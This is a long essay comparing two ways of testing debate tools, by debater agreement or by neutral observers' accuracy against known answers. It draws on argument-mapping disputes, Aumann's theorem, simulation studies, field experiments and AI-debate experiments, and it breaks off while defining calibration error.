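# Judging Debate Tools by What Neutral Observers Learn, Not by Whether Debaters Agree

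## Two ways to tell whether a debate tool works

A debate-structuring tool is any software, diagram or set of rules that organises how people state, link and answer arguments on a disputed question. Examples include courtroom procedure, the timed speeches of a school debate, websites that sort comments into columns for and against, and experiments in which two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. Such a tool could bring the people arguing closer together, or it could help a listener work out who is right. It may do one well and the other badly, so a claim that it "works" means little unless we know which one the tester measured.

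### A small argument map and the people around it

The argument map, one of the simplest of these tools, is a diagram with claims in boxes and lines showing which claims support or attack which. In *Some Benefits and Limitations of Modern Argument Map Representation*, Charles Rathkopf (2024) maps an argument by the Roman poet Lucretius. The top box reads "You should not fear death." A bracket underneath joins it to two boxes that together support it, "Death is not bad for you" and "It is irrational to fear what is not bad for you." Below "Death is not bad for you" are two more claims, that the state before birth is not bad for you and that being dead is just like the state before birth in all relevant respects. The map contains five claims and two inferences, with lines replacing words such as "therefore".

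A reader checks the map one inference at a time. Following Rathkopf's procedure, the reader tries to imagine a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, then asks whether the premises that the map doesn't support further are likely to be true. Someone who thinks that death takes away a future will reject the box that likens death to the time before birth, and can follow the lines up from there to see that the conclusion has lost its support. Rathkopf then adds a second branch, from Epicurus, which argues that you will not be there to perceive death when it comes, and that you should not fear what you will never perceive. This branch doesn't depend on the first. Maps of whole public controversies often leave out the steps within each argument. Jeffrey Yoshimi, in *Mapping the Structure of Debate*, treats each complete argument as a single point and joins the points with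 links of "support" and "dispute".

A controversy of that size involves more people than the ones arguing. In a dispute over whether to keep an old nuclear power plant running, the debaters are the people (or AI systems) who argue for one side. A neutral observer follows the dispute without arguing a side or gaining from either outcome, and is called a judge when asked for a verdict. Decision-makers, such as the legislators who vote on the plant's future, have to act on the result. One person can fill two of these roles. A juror, for example, is both a neutral observer and a decision-maker. A legislator is also a decision-maker, but may have made an earlier promise to voters and so is hardly neutral.

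The agreement test scores a tool by how much closer the debaters' views are after using it. The accuracy test scores it by how much closer neutral observers' judgments are to the correct answer. Suppose a claim is true, and one debater starts out 90% confident in it while the other is 10% confident. After an hour with some tool, they are at 50% and 30%. The gap between them has shrunk from 80 points to 20, so the tool does well on the agreement test. But if the observers fell from 50% to 35% over the same hour, the tool did harm by the accuracy test. With a different tool, the debaters might stay at 90% and 10% while the observers rise from 50% to 75%. That tool would fail the agreement test but do well on the accuracy test.

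Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, since the experimenters only have to ask the debaters what they think before and after. Measuring accuracy requires a known answer, which is a correct answer that the experimenters have and keep from the observers. Many of the questions people most want to argue about don't have a known answer.

### Alexander, Joyce and the question of who a map is for

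An exchange that began in May 2026 shows how much the choice matters. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Scott Alexander (2026) told the builders of debate tools to give up. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a grants programme that receives many proposals to "solve debate" or "map arguments". He turns them all down, and says he has watched a dozen such projects fail. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) released the post as an episode on 20 May.

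Alexander's main complaint is that real arguments do not fit in boxes. For example, someone might say that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. An arrow from that claim to "lockdowns are bad" is worthless, even if the claim is true. Reaching that conclusion would require estimating the economic damage, every other harm and the benefits of a particular lockdown, comparing them, and having a theory of how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. A critic could still reject the calculation on the grounds that lockdowns violate civil rights. Alexander grants that adding more boxes helps, but he argues that the diagram still presents a judgment of probability as though it were a syllogism, and that it teaches people to point at one link and shout "fallacy".

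He also doubts that there are many false links to find. When people do rely on a false claim, they usually drop it under pressure and carry on with other reasons. His example is a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. Neither side had a fact wrong, and the closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion (a runaway increase in AI capability), while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually do.

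A debate app also has to attract users. Like a dating app, it is useless until it has enough people to pair each newcomer with a willing partner, and logical accuracy attracts people less than sex does. Alexander thinks that people online enjoy taking potshots and only stumble into arguments afterwards. He includes himself, because he likes publishing his opinion and does not enjoy defending it. Finally, he notes that people have been arguing for two thousand years, yet he can't name any app or institution that changed the mechanics of argument and caught on. His closest example is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, but it is a community with no special format.

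Jamie Joyce replied in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* on behalf of the Society Library, a non-profit that Joyce founded to map public controversies. Joyce discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote the reply to imitate Alexander's style, and says this was for fun. Joyce is responsible for the positions, but the swagger and some of the analogies may come from Claude.

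Joyce accepts that nobody can build an app to settle fights on Twitter, and says that the Society Library has no interest in making two strangers' opinions converge. Joyce sees an argument map as a tool for everyone outside the argument, such as a council member who must vote tomorrow, a policy analyst, a mediator, a student or an undecided citizen. Joyce compares the map to a trial record, which is for the jury, the appeal court and later generations of law students rather than the lawyers who cross-examine each other. In effect, Joyce rejects the agreement test and asks for something much closer to the accuracy test.

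The showpiece is the Society Library's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Researchers extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references, including seismic safety hearings, economic assessments, government archives and activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years for one person working full time, and stopped when the grant ran out. The map is too big to fit on one screen. Joyce calls it messy and unfinished. In *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the Society Library's founder apologises for the unprocessed data.

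Joyce's evidence that the Society Library's work helps people judge better consists of clients and praise. A mediator brought the Society Library in to help cities with ballot decisions, a senator and a think tank asked what policy to pass, OpenAI's policy team asked for maps, and more than thirty university students learned the methods and reported "new sight". Outside descriptions are similar. The programme of FWD50 (2021), a conference, advertises a case study of a divided city council that used one of the Society Library's decision-making models, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *City-level decision making tool* relays the verdict "mindset shattering". These examples show that some people with decisions to make wanted the product, which is relevant to Alexander's doubts about demand. But none of them compares the judgments of people who had a map with those of similar people who didn't, on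 questions whose answers could be checked, so they don't show whether users were better informed or just impressed.

### Which objections survive the change of user

Finding users is a different problem when the user is an outsider. Someone reading a map needs no opponent, so users don't have to be paired, and the map can be useful even if its only reader is a council member with a vote tomorrow. But outsiders still have to want it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why is argument mapping not more common in EA/rationality* observes that the debate-mapping site Kialo mainly helps beginners, who are least likely to care about every nuance. Joyce partly concedes this, remarking that people will do this kind of work only when forced, and says that the Society Library will turn its maps into a report, a decision model or a chatbot for whoever asks. That is sensible, but if the council member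 reads a short brief and never opens the map, the test must be whether the brief makes the council member's judgment more accurate.

Judging debate tools by what observers learn also weakens Alexander's historical objection, though less than Joyce thinks. Joyce counts Socratic questioning, Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* (which sets out objections, replies and resolutions) and all of law as argument mapping, a definition broad enough to cover most careful writing. Joyce also offers Wikipedia as a counterexample while admitting that it is not an argument map. Trials, a better example, have structured disputes for the benefit of listeners for centuries, and nobody calls a trial a failure because the prosecutor and defence counsel still disagree at the end. The survival of trials shows that people find them useful or at least tolerable, but not how often they reach the truth.

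On false facts, Joyce agrees with Alexander that disputes usually come from how people weigh different kinds of evidence. But the change of user matters more here than the reply claims. Two seasoned opponents may share all the relevant facts, while a newcomer does not and can hold a false belief that both debaters would easily correct. A map could help with that, but it would not help the newcomer decide how far to trust a theoretical argument over a track record, which was the main obstacle on Alexander's panel.

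Judging a tool by what neutral observers learn does not answer the complaint that arguments are hard to map. A diagram that distorts an argument distorts it for everyone, and an outsider is less likely than a debater to notice. Joyce's separate answer is to make the maps richer. The lockdown question breaks up into sub-questions, each with its own evidence and counterarguments, and the Society Library uses more than twenty kinds of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable". Alexander had anticipated this answer and asked whether someone who draws that many circles is by then working against the idea of a map.

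Rathkopf's analysis, which predates the quarrel and covers simpler maps with only premises and conclusions, partly supports each side. Rathkopf identifies four kinds of argument that map badly: reductio ad absurdum (assuming a claim in order to derive an absurdity from it), accusations that an opponent has used one word in two senses, refutations by logical analogy, and mathematical arguments. All four require the arguer to discuss the wording or logic of an argument, which is hard to show with boxes and lines. Weighing costs against benefits is not on the list. Rathkopf also allows an inference to meet a looser standard than strict proof, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", so a map doesn't have to be a syllogism. But his maps are easy to read because readers judge each branch separately, and that rule is awkward for the lockdown case. The verdict depends on whether the economic damage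 in one branch outweighs the lives saved in another, and readers have to make that comparison outside the map.

### Mill's bystander and Davis's third parties

Joyce looks for the origins of argument maps in Aristotle's *Topics*, where Aristotle says that practice in puzzling over both sides of a subject makes truth and error easier to detect. In his account, the person doing the puzzling benefits. The idea that someone who only watches can benefit has a clearer source in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion."

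In his defence of free discussion, Mill admits that even the freest discussion does not cure people of sectarianism and often makes it worse, because partisans reject a truth all the more violently when it comes from someone they regard as an opponent. He therefore expected open debate to score badly on the agreement test, sometimes with debaters ending further apart than they began. He still thought debate worth having because the collision of opinions benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", provided the bystander hears both sides. Few people, in his view, can judge well between two positions when only one of them has an advocate. Mill offered all this as an observation about human nature, with no data. He also held that in the most common case rival doctrines "share the truth between them", and a test in which observers pick the winning side gives no credit to those who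 see that.

Zack M. Davis (2023) reaches a similar view in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* by asking why debate should work at all. People tend to rationalise. Once they have settled on a conclusion, they look for more arguments in its favour and become more committed to it. Debate assigns one group to find arguments for a belief and another to find arguments against it, so each group finds arguments that the other's bias would lead it to miss. The debaters are already too committed to make use of both sets of arguments, which is why Davis says the benefits "mostly accrue to third parties", while the participants rarely change their minds.

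Davis was writing against fellow members of an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and part of the dispute was about whether discussions should aim for agreement. According to *On "aiming for convergence on truth"*, Duncan Sabien had proposed that people in a discussion should aim to converge on the truth, whereas Davis wanted them to aim for the truth without caring much whether they converged. The post largely sides with Sabien.

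Davis claims only that listeners do better out of debate than the debaters, not that they do well, and one commenter on Davis's post was less impressed than Davis by how well trials and school debates find the truth. Two of the flaws Davis lists directly affect the audience. First, picking out one hypothesis from all possible ones can take more evidence than confirming or refuting it afterwards, so much of the thinking may be over before anyone starts to argue about it. Second, a defence team that finds evidence helpful to the prosecution has no incentive to report it to the court, and the prosecution may never find it.

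## Agreement among debaters as a test

To score a tool by agreement, an experimenter has to put a number on how far apart the debaters are, once before they use the tool and once after. If the dispute is about a single claim, each debater can state a probability that it is true, and the distance between them is the difference:

gap = |p₁ − p₂|

The tool's score is the gap before minus the gap after. The tool in the earlier example, which narrowed the gap from 80 points to 20, scores 60. With more than two debaters, the experimenter averages the gap over every pair. But percentage points work badly for unlikely events. The gap between 50% and 51% is about the same size as the gap between 0.01% and 1%, but in the second case one person thinks the event is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

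Most disputes involve many claims, and then the experimenter can ask each debater to mark every claim true or false and compare the two lists:

agreement = 1 − (claims judged differently ÷ all claims)

Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, divides by the number of claims because five differences mean much more in a debate over 10 claims than in a debate over 100. For a group, Kopecky again averages over all pairs. The measure also works for people who have no opinion on some claims. The experimenter counts how many opinions one person would have to add, drop or reverse to match the other person's. If two people are three changes apart on five claims, they agree 40%.

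A looser method is to have the debaters write statements they all accept. This suits negotiators, who need a text that everyone will sign. But the number of statements means little by itself, because people can always agree to vague ones like "safety matters". Counting the claims that debaters agree on has a milder version of the same problem, since the result depends on who chose the claims. Two people could agree on 95% of the entries in the Society Library's map of the Diablo Canyon debate and still disagree about whether to close the plant.

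### Why agreement could be a sign of truth

The agreement test needs no known answer, and it also relies on the people who know the subject best. An experienced opponent has heard the usual arguments and has replies ready, so an argument that sways them has passed a harder test than one that sways a passer-by.

Agreement can also be evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two people independently answer yes-or-no questions, where either answer is equally likely in advance, and each person is right 80% of the time. Both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. When they agree, they will be right 94% of the time.

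In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when two people must agree. Suppose Ann and Ben have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. Each then learns something private and updates correctly. If their new estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition. For Ben's estimate to be common knowledge, Ann must know it, Ben must know that she knows it, Ann must know that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

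To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 70%. Then Ann and Ben commonly know they are in some set of possible situations, and Ann's estimate would be 70% whatever she had privately learned within that set. (If some private information would have led her to 60%, and Ben couldn't rule out that she had it, her estimate would not be common knowledge.) Averaged over everything she might have learned, the probability of the event across the whole set is also 70%. By the same reasoning, Ben's estimate equals the probability of the event across that set. Since they share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so Ben's estimate must also be 70%.

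John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that Ann and Ben can reach common knowledge of their estimates by taking turns announcing them. If each could have learned only finitely many things, they will agree after finitely many rounds, without describing their evidence. When Ann says 70% and Ben still says 30%, she learns that he probably has strong evidence on the other side, and she adjusts. Under these conditions, lasting disagreement shows that something has gone wrong. Someone may be updating badly, lying, or wrongly suspecting the other of lying. A tool that fixed those faults would lead the debaters to agree, which is the best theoretical reason to measure whether they do.

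However, ideal reasoners can agree and still leave most of what they know unused. Suppose Ann sees the result of one fair coin toss and Ben sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Each puts the chance at 50%, whatever they saw. They agree at once and their estimates are common knowledge, but neither has learned anything. If they had told each other what they saw, they would both know the answer. A debate in which people share their evidence can therefore be useful even when their estimates are already the same.

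The common prior is also a strong assumption. Two people who trust theoretical arguments to different degrees, like members of Alexander's panel about AI, may still disagree after sharing every fact, and the theorem gives no reason to think that either has made a mistake.

Double crux is a practical method in Aumann's spirit. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, whose advice to aim for convergence Davis opposed, wrote a guide to it. If changing your mind about a claim would also change your mind about the main question, that claim is a crux for you. The partners look for a double crux, a claim they disagree on that is a crux for both. Say Ann wants to keep a nuclear plant open because she thinks gas would replace it, and Ben wants to close it because he thinks solar power and batteries would. If each would switch sides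 on learning that the other was right about the replacement, they can stop arguing about the plant and look at the plans for the grid. They make the question specific enough to check, investigate it, and see whether their views on the plant have changed. If they haven't, the claim was not a crux and they look for another.

Double crux avoids one of Alexander's complaints, because the partners don't waste time on claims that neither of them relies on. It works best when much of the disagreement depends on one checkable claim. If Ann has six weak reasons for keeping the plant, and losing any one of them wouldn't change her position at all, she has no crux to offer.

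Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, note that in studies of adolescents and young adults, dialogue aimed at consensus led to better learning than dialogue aimed at persuasion. The studies could detect this benefit because they looked at learning. They give a reason to tell students to seek consensus, but not to grade them on reaching it.

### How people come to agree on something false

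The 94% figure above depends on the two people making their mistakes independently. If they both rely on the same newspaper, and it is right 80% of the time, they will always agree and will be right 80% of the time. The same is true if Ben adopts whatever Ann thinks. If a debate tool only made Ben defer to Ann, it would pass the agreement test by raising agreement from 68% of questions to 100%, but each of them would be right exactly as often as before.

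Deference is often sensible. If Ann were right 95% of the time, Ben would improve by copying her. But the agreement score would be the same if he copied someone who was right 60% of the time, so an experimenter can't use it to judge whether he chose well.

People also say they agree when they don't. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants picked which of three lines was as long as a given line, a task that people almost never get wrong alone. Each participant answered after a group of actors had unanimously given a wrong answer, and about a third of participants' answers followed the actors. Conformity fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately. An experimenter can reduce this problem by collecting estimates in private, as the Delphi method does with anonymous rounds. But privacy doesn't help with shared mistakes, because people who sincerely believe the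 same falsehood will write it down too.

Philosophers of argument have had a similar quarrel. The theory of pragma-dialectics treats argument as a rule-governed discussion for resolving a difference of opinion. Lumer belongs to a rival camp that judges arguments by whether they lead to justified belief. These critics grant that the pragma-dialectical rules have some value for finding things out, but object that the theory's basic set-up is aimed at consensus.

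### Simulated debates with a known truth

In a computer simulation the programmer decides what is true, so it is easy to measure both agreement and accuracy. *Debate Dynamics* (Betz, 2013) devotes one part to whether exchanging arguments overcomes disagreement and another to whether it brings opponents closer to the truth.

The simulated debaters, or agents, argue over a list of claims. Each agent takes a position by judging every claim true or false. An argument has premises and a conclusion, and all agents accept that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Each argument therefore rules out some positions. After "P and Q, therefore R", an agent can still reject R, but only if it also rejects P or Q. An agent whose position has been ruled out moves to one that is still possible, changing as few opinions as it can. In an illustration from Kopecky, whose models use the same framework,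 two arguments cut the 32 possible positions on five claims to 26.

Betz gives the agents different ways of choosing arguments. An agent that "fortifies" argues from premises it accepts to a conclusion it accepts. An agent that "converts" also argues for a conclusion it accepts, but from premises its opponent accepts. "Attack" and "undercut" are versions of these in which the opponent must reject the conclusion. Agreement is the share of matching claims from the formula above, and closeness to the truth is the share of claims an agent has right. This second score is crude because it treats "the Earth is 3 billion years old" and "the Earth is 700,000 years old" as equally false.

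Betz is fairly optimistic about argument, as his book's subtitle, *How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs*, suggests. If the arguments never rule out the true position, a debate that continues until only one position is left ends with everyone agreeing and everyone right. But most debates stop long before then, and in those debates greater agreement doesn't always mean the debaters are closer to the truth.

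An argument can increase agreement between debaters while making one of them less accurate, or reduce agreement while making one of them more accurate. Suppose there are three claims, all true. Ann thinks all three are false, while Ben gets only the third right, so they agree on two. Someone then argues that if the first two claims are false, so is the third. This is consistent with all three being true, but it rules out Ben's position. He can resolve the conflict by changing his mind about any one claim. If he changes his mind about the third, he agrees with Ann completely and is wrong about everything. If he changes his mind about the first or second instead, he gets two claims right but agrees with Ann on only one.

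In Kopecky's own simulations, groups of agents polarise even though every agent is consistent and responds to every argument. Polarisation is strongest when agents keep fortifying their own beliefs, and it falls when they argue from what others believe. Kopecky concludes that polarisation among people isn't automatically evidence that any of them reasoned badly. This is consistent with Aumann's result, which assumes a common prior that these agents lack. They only have to avoid contradicting the arguments they have heard, and many different positions can do that. Debaters can therefore all reason well and still get a low agreement score.

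Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement*, built a model in which any consensus is a mistake. Six agents discuss options A, B and C. Option A is best for half of them and worst for the other half, B is the reverse, and C is everyone's second-best. The agents don't know this at first. The program deals out 90 arguments at random, 30 for each option, and each agent prefers whichever option its own arguments support most strongly. In each round one agent passes an argument to another. The discussion ends when all six prefer the same option, or when enough arguments have spread to make consensus impossible. An agent that had heard all 90 arguments would know its own interests, so the group can agree only while at least one agent is ill-informed.

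The simulation compares two styles of argument. Advocates usually argue for the option they currently like best. Diplomats do the same, except that they never argue for the option their listener likes least. Which style led to more agreement depended on how much the interests of the group's two halves differed. When they differed sharply, 41% of diplomat groups reached a consensus, against 8% of advocate groups. When they differed only slightly, 16% of diplomat groups did, against 95% of advocate groups. Each percentage comes from 1,000 simulated discussions.

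The agents' initial beliefs explain this. If their interests are similar, their first impressions are mostly noise, and a few agents may happen to favour the same option. Advocates then pass on their arguments for it and soon win over the whole group. Among diplomats, one or two who dislike that option are enough to hold up agreement, because nobody will argue for it to them. If the agents' interests are very different, most know fairly well from the start what suits them. Advocates then deepen the division, while diplomats, who cannot argue for A or B to their opponents, spread arguments for C.

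An experimenter who used only the agreement test would recommend bluntness in one setting and tact in the other. In both cases, the recommended style would produce more agreement because it left more groups misinformed about their own interests. That result is partly built in, since Stein and colleagues designed the model so that well-informed agents disagree. "Truth" in the model means knowing what is good for you, not whether a power plant is safe, so the percentages don't measure how often people who agree about a fact are wrong. The model does show that the style of argument that produces more agreement can change with how much people know at the start. The paper doesn't treat consensus as bad, and mentions emergencies in which any decision may be better than none.

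### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

The agents in these models change their opinions whenever an argument requires it, without minding. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, take over Betz's framework and make changing one's mind costly. Two debaters argue, in the main version over three claims, and each wants to maximise

payoff = w × (true beliefs at the end) − (changes of opinion along the way)

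The weight w is the number of changes of opinion that a debater will put up with in return for one more true belief.

Each debater also has a strategy for choosing arguments. The premises can be ones that the debater accepts or rejects, or ones that the opponent accepts or rejects, and the conclusion has the same four possibilities. That makes 16 strategies, and a seventeenth is to refuse to debate. The "bold" strategies are the best for finding the truth. In one of these, debaters argue from their own beliefs to a conclusion they reject, so they attack their own position and have to keep revising it. "Compromising" strategies mix the beliefs of both debaters. Some lead to quick agreement, while others leave the debaters in disagreement for a long time.

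Handfield and colleagues then look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither debater could do better by switching alone. When the debaters care little about truth, both refuse to argue. Because they started with random opinions, on average they stay right on about half the claims and agree on about half, so a tool that merely got them to stop arguing would change neither score. When they care a great deal about truth and the debate is short, both use the bold strategy. In between, one debater is bold and the other compromises, benefiting from the partner's work while changing fewer opinions. The pair is somewhat less accurate than if both were bold. The paper compares this to two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would prefer that the other shovel but would rather shovel than stay stuck.

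Debaters who care more about truth usually get closer to it, but in a narrow range, caring more makes them less accurate. In that range no fixed choice of strategies is stable, so debaters have to mix them unpredictably, as in rock, paper, scissors. A mixture is stable only if it gives the opponent no reason to favour one strategy over another. If the opponent starts to care more about truth, the debater can restore that balance only by choosing unhelpful arguments more often, which makes both less accurate. People rarely calculate equilibria while arguing, so this finding is better read as a warning against assuming that sincere debaters are enough than as a prediction of how sincere people behave.

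Mistakes affect the agreement test more. In the basic model, nobody accepts an argument that rules out the truth. Once debaters sometimes do, they can lose the true position for good, and further argument may move them even farther from it. Bold debaters keep arguing until only one position is left, so if they have lost the true position, they will agree completely on one that is at least partly wrong. In long debates, pairs that get stuck and stop early can end up more accurate, so an experimenter would do better to welcome a stalemate in these cases than to count it as a failure.

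Reluctance to change one's mind is also more reasonable than it looks, because a refutation shows that a combination of beliefs is wrong but not which of the remaining combinations is right. In the three-claim example above, Ben gave up a refuted position and could have ended up with no true beliefs. Handfield and colleagues argue that people in this situation have good reason to make the smallest change they can.

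The model's accuracy score is the average over the two debaters. Nobody in the model listens without taking part, so the score doesn't measure what a neutral observer would learn. The model does suggest one reason an observer might learn more than the debaters. Someone who has never taken a position can follow an argument without giving one up.

### What taking a side does to people

So far the debaters' stubbornness has been an assumption. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele looked for it in field experiments at two international debating competitions, reported in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). It is usually hard to tell whether arguing for something makes people believe it, because people tend to argue for what they already believe. At these competitions the organisers assign sides at random shortly before each debate, so any average difference in belief between the two sides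 must come from the assignment.

The experimenters surveyed the debaters after they had learned their side and prepared, and again after the debate. Even before the debate, debaters gave more credence to factual claims that helped the side they had drawn, and were more confident in the strength of its position. The difference remained after they had heard the other side's best arguments for an hour. It also remained when the experimenters paid ten times as much for accurate answers, which makes it unlikely that the debaters were only pretending to believe in their side.

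The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, perhaps because experienced debaters, who switch sides from one round to the next, have learned to keep some distance from the positions they argue. But these debaters had no previous stake in their side and knew it had been chosen at random. A politician or campaigner who has defended a position for years has many more reasons to believe in it. If a debate tool assigns people to sides, as school debates do, the assignment itself will push them apart and lower the tool's agreement score, even if the arguments are excellent.

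Part of the explanation may be that people are not very critical of their own arguments. Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved short logic problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other things, none of the apples are organic, and the participant has to say what follows about the fruit in the shop. The valid conclusion is that some of the fruit isn't organic, though it is tempting to conclude that none of it is. Participants then saw answers and reasons from other people and could change their own answers. For one problem, the argument presented as someone else's was really the participant's own, and the experimenters had altered the record so that the participant seemed to have given a different answer.

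Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it defended a wrong answer than if it defended a right one. People who had failed to see a flaw in their own argument could often see it when they thought the argument was someone else's.

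This fits Davis's account of debate, in which each side finds errors that the other's bias hides but rarely changes its own mind. A debate can therefore expose many errors and still score badly on agreement. However, the experiments used logic problems with definite answers, whereas an argument about tax policy might be rejected because it is bad or only because it is unwelcome.

Better participants, more time and a shared wish to understand the disagreement might help debaters agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried this with the risks of AI and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For eight weeks in 2023, 22 people took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" camp consisted of experts on AI and its risks. The "sceptics" were mostly superforecasters,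 people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both camps estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably drastic collapse, by 2100.

The concerned camp's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Neither camp had moved much towards the other, so by the agreement test, two months of work by well-informed people had achieved almost nothing.

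But the participants had also looked for cruxes among questions about what would happen by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and how much their view of the long-term risk would change if it did or didn't happen. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one point on average.

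The project ruled out some popular explanations for the disagreement. The camps had engaged with each other's arguments at length, so they had not simply misunderstood each other, and their expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Their longer-run expectations mattered much more, as did their readiness to believe in a drastic break with the past. Both camps thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, far closer than on the narrower question.

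An outsider who assumed that one camp hadn't read the other's arguments, or that the sceptics didn't believe in powerful AI, could learn otherwise from the report. The Institute didn't test whether readers' forecasts improved, and nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet. The questions for 2030 will have answers much sooner, but if the participants are right about how they will react to them, most of their disagreement will remain.

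## Measuring the accuracy of neutral observers

To score observers without waiting decades for answers, experimenters choose questions whose answers are already known. They record each observer's first judgment, then randomly assign the observer to use the tool or a comparison, such as the same information in plain prose. Finally, they record a second judgment and score it against the known answer.

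### Setting up the experiment

The questions have to be hard for the observers and still have clear answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. The researchers picked questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judges chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

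Public controversies supply fewer suitable questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They kept the 121 claims that met all their conditions, including that a false version would sound plausible, the wording didn't give away the answer, and the answer wouldn't soon go out of date.

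The official answers used to score judges can be wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it arguable 10% of the time and leaned against it or rejected it 3% of the time. The researchers concluded that even an excellent judge would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time, so a score of 84% in this experiment is better than it looks.

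The first judgment matters because some observers know the answer before they start. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, accuracy rose by 6.9 points to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell by 1.4 points to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI adviser. The 8.3-point difference between these changes is a fairer estimate of the debate's advantage than the gap of about 10 points in final accuracy, because the debate group started 1.8 points ahead. First judgments also let experimenters count the people who moved in each direction. If ten observers go from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, twenty have changed their minds but overall accuracy stays the same.

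Random assignment keeps the more careful or better-informed observers from ending up in one group. Michael and colleagues fell short of this because they began collecting debates in February 2023 but added their comparison condition only in June, when the set of debaters had changed. They ran extra checks, but some of the difference they found could still come from who took part and how practiced those people were.

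Experimenters should also randomise which debater defends the true answer and whose argument the judge reads first. Otherwise, observers may learn to favour the first speaker, for example. Timing can also give the answer away. Debaters defending a wrong answer often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues showed judges neither speech until both were ready.

Experimenters also have to decide how many disputes each observer will judge. Rahman and colleagues ran 896 sessions with 68 people. Reusing observers this way requires fewer participants, but one unusual person can affect many results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged only one dispute, so no verdict could be influenced by an earlier one. This takes more people. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 200 participants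 to detect a medium-sized effect, and they used 507.

### Accuracy, Brier score and calibration

The simplest score is

accuracy = right verdicts ÷ all verdicts

If observers give probabilities, a verdict counts as right when they put more than 50% on the correct answer. Accuracy therefore treats an observer who is 51% sure of the truth the same as one who is 99% sure.

The Brier score uses the probability itself:

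Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the observer gives to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Experimenters average the score over all judgments, and lower is better. Complete confidence scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, while an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the score, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.)

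Observers can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 70% likely. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100%, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Any answer other than 70% gives an expected score above 0.21, which is worse.

Michael and colleagues used a different score with the same property, the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer. They also subtracted 0.05 for each extra round the judge asked for, because without this penalty a judge might wait until the debaters had quoted most of the story. A judge who immediately answers 50% scores −1. Judges who heard a single human adviser were right 74% of the time, yet their average score was −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. Even without the penalty, their confident mistakes lowered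 their average so much that they did no better than someone who had learned nothing.

Accuracy and the Brier score can rank two groups differently. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had people question an AI model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The group that first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers was right 73% of the time, against 69% for the group that went straight to questioning, though this difference could be due to chance. The readers' Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. Reading good arguments on both sides may make observers less sure of all their answers, including the correct ones.

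Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. To measure it, experimenters sort judgments into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its judgments that were right:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of judgments in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

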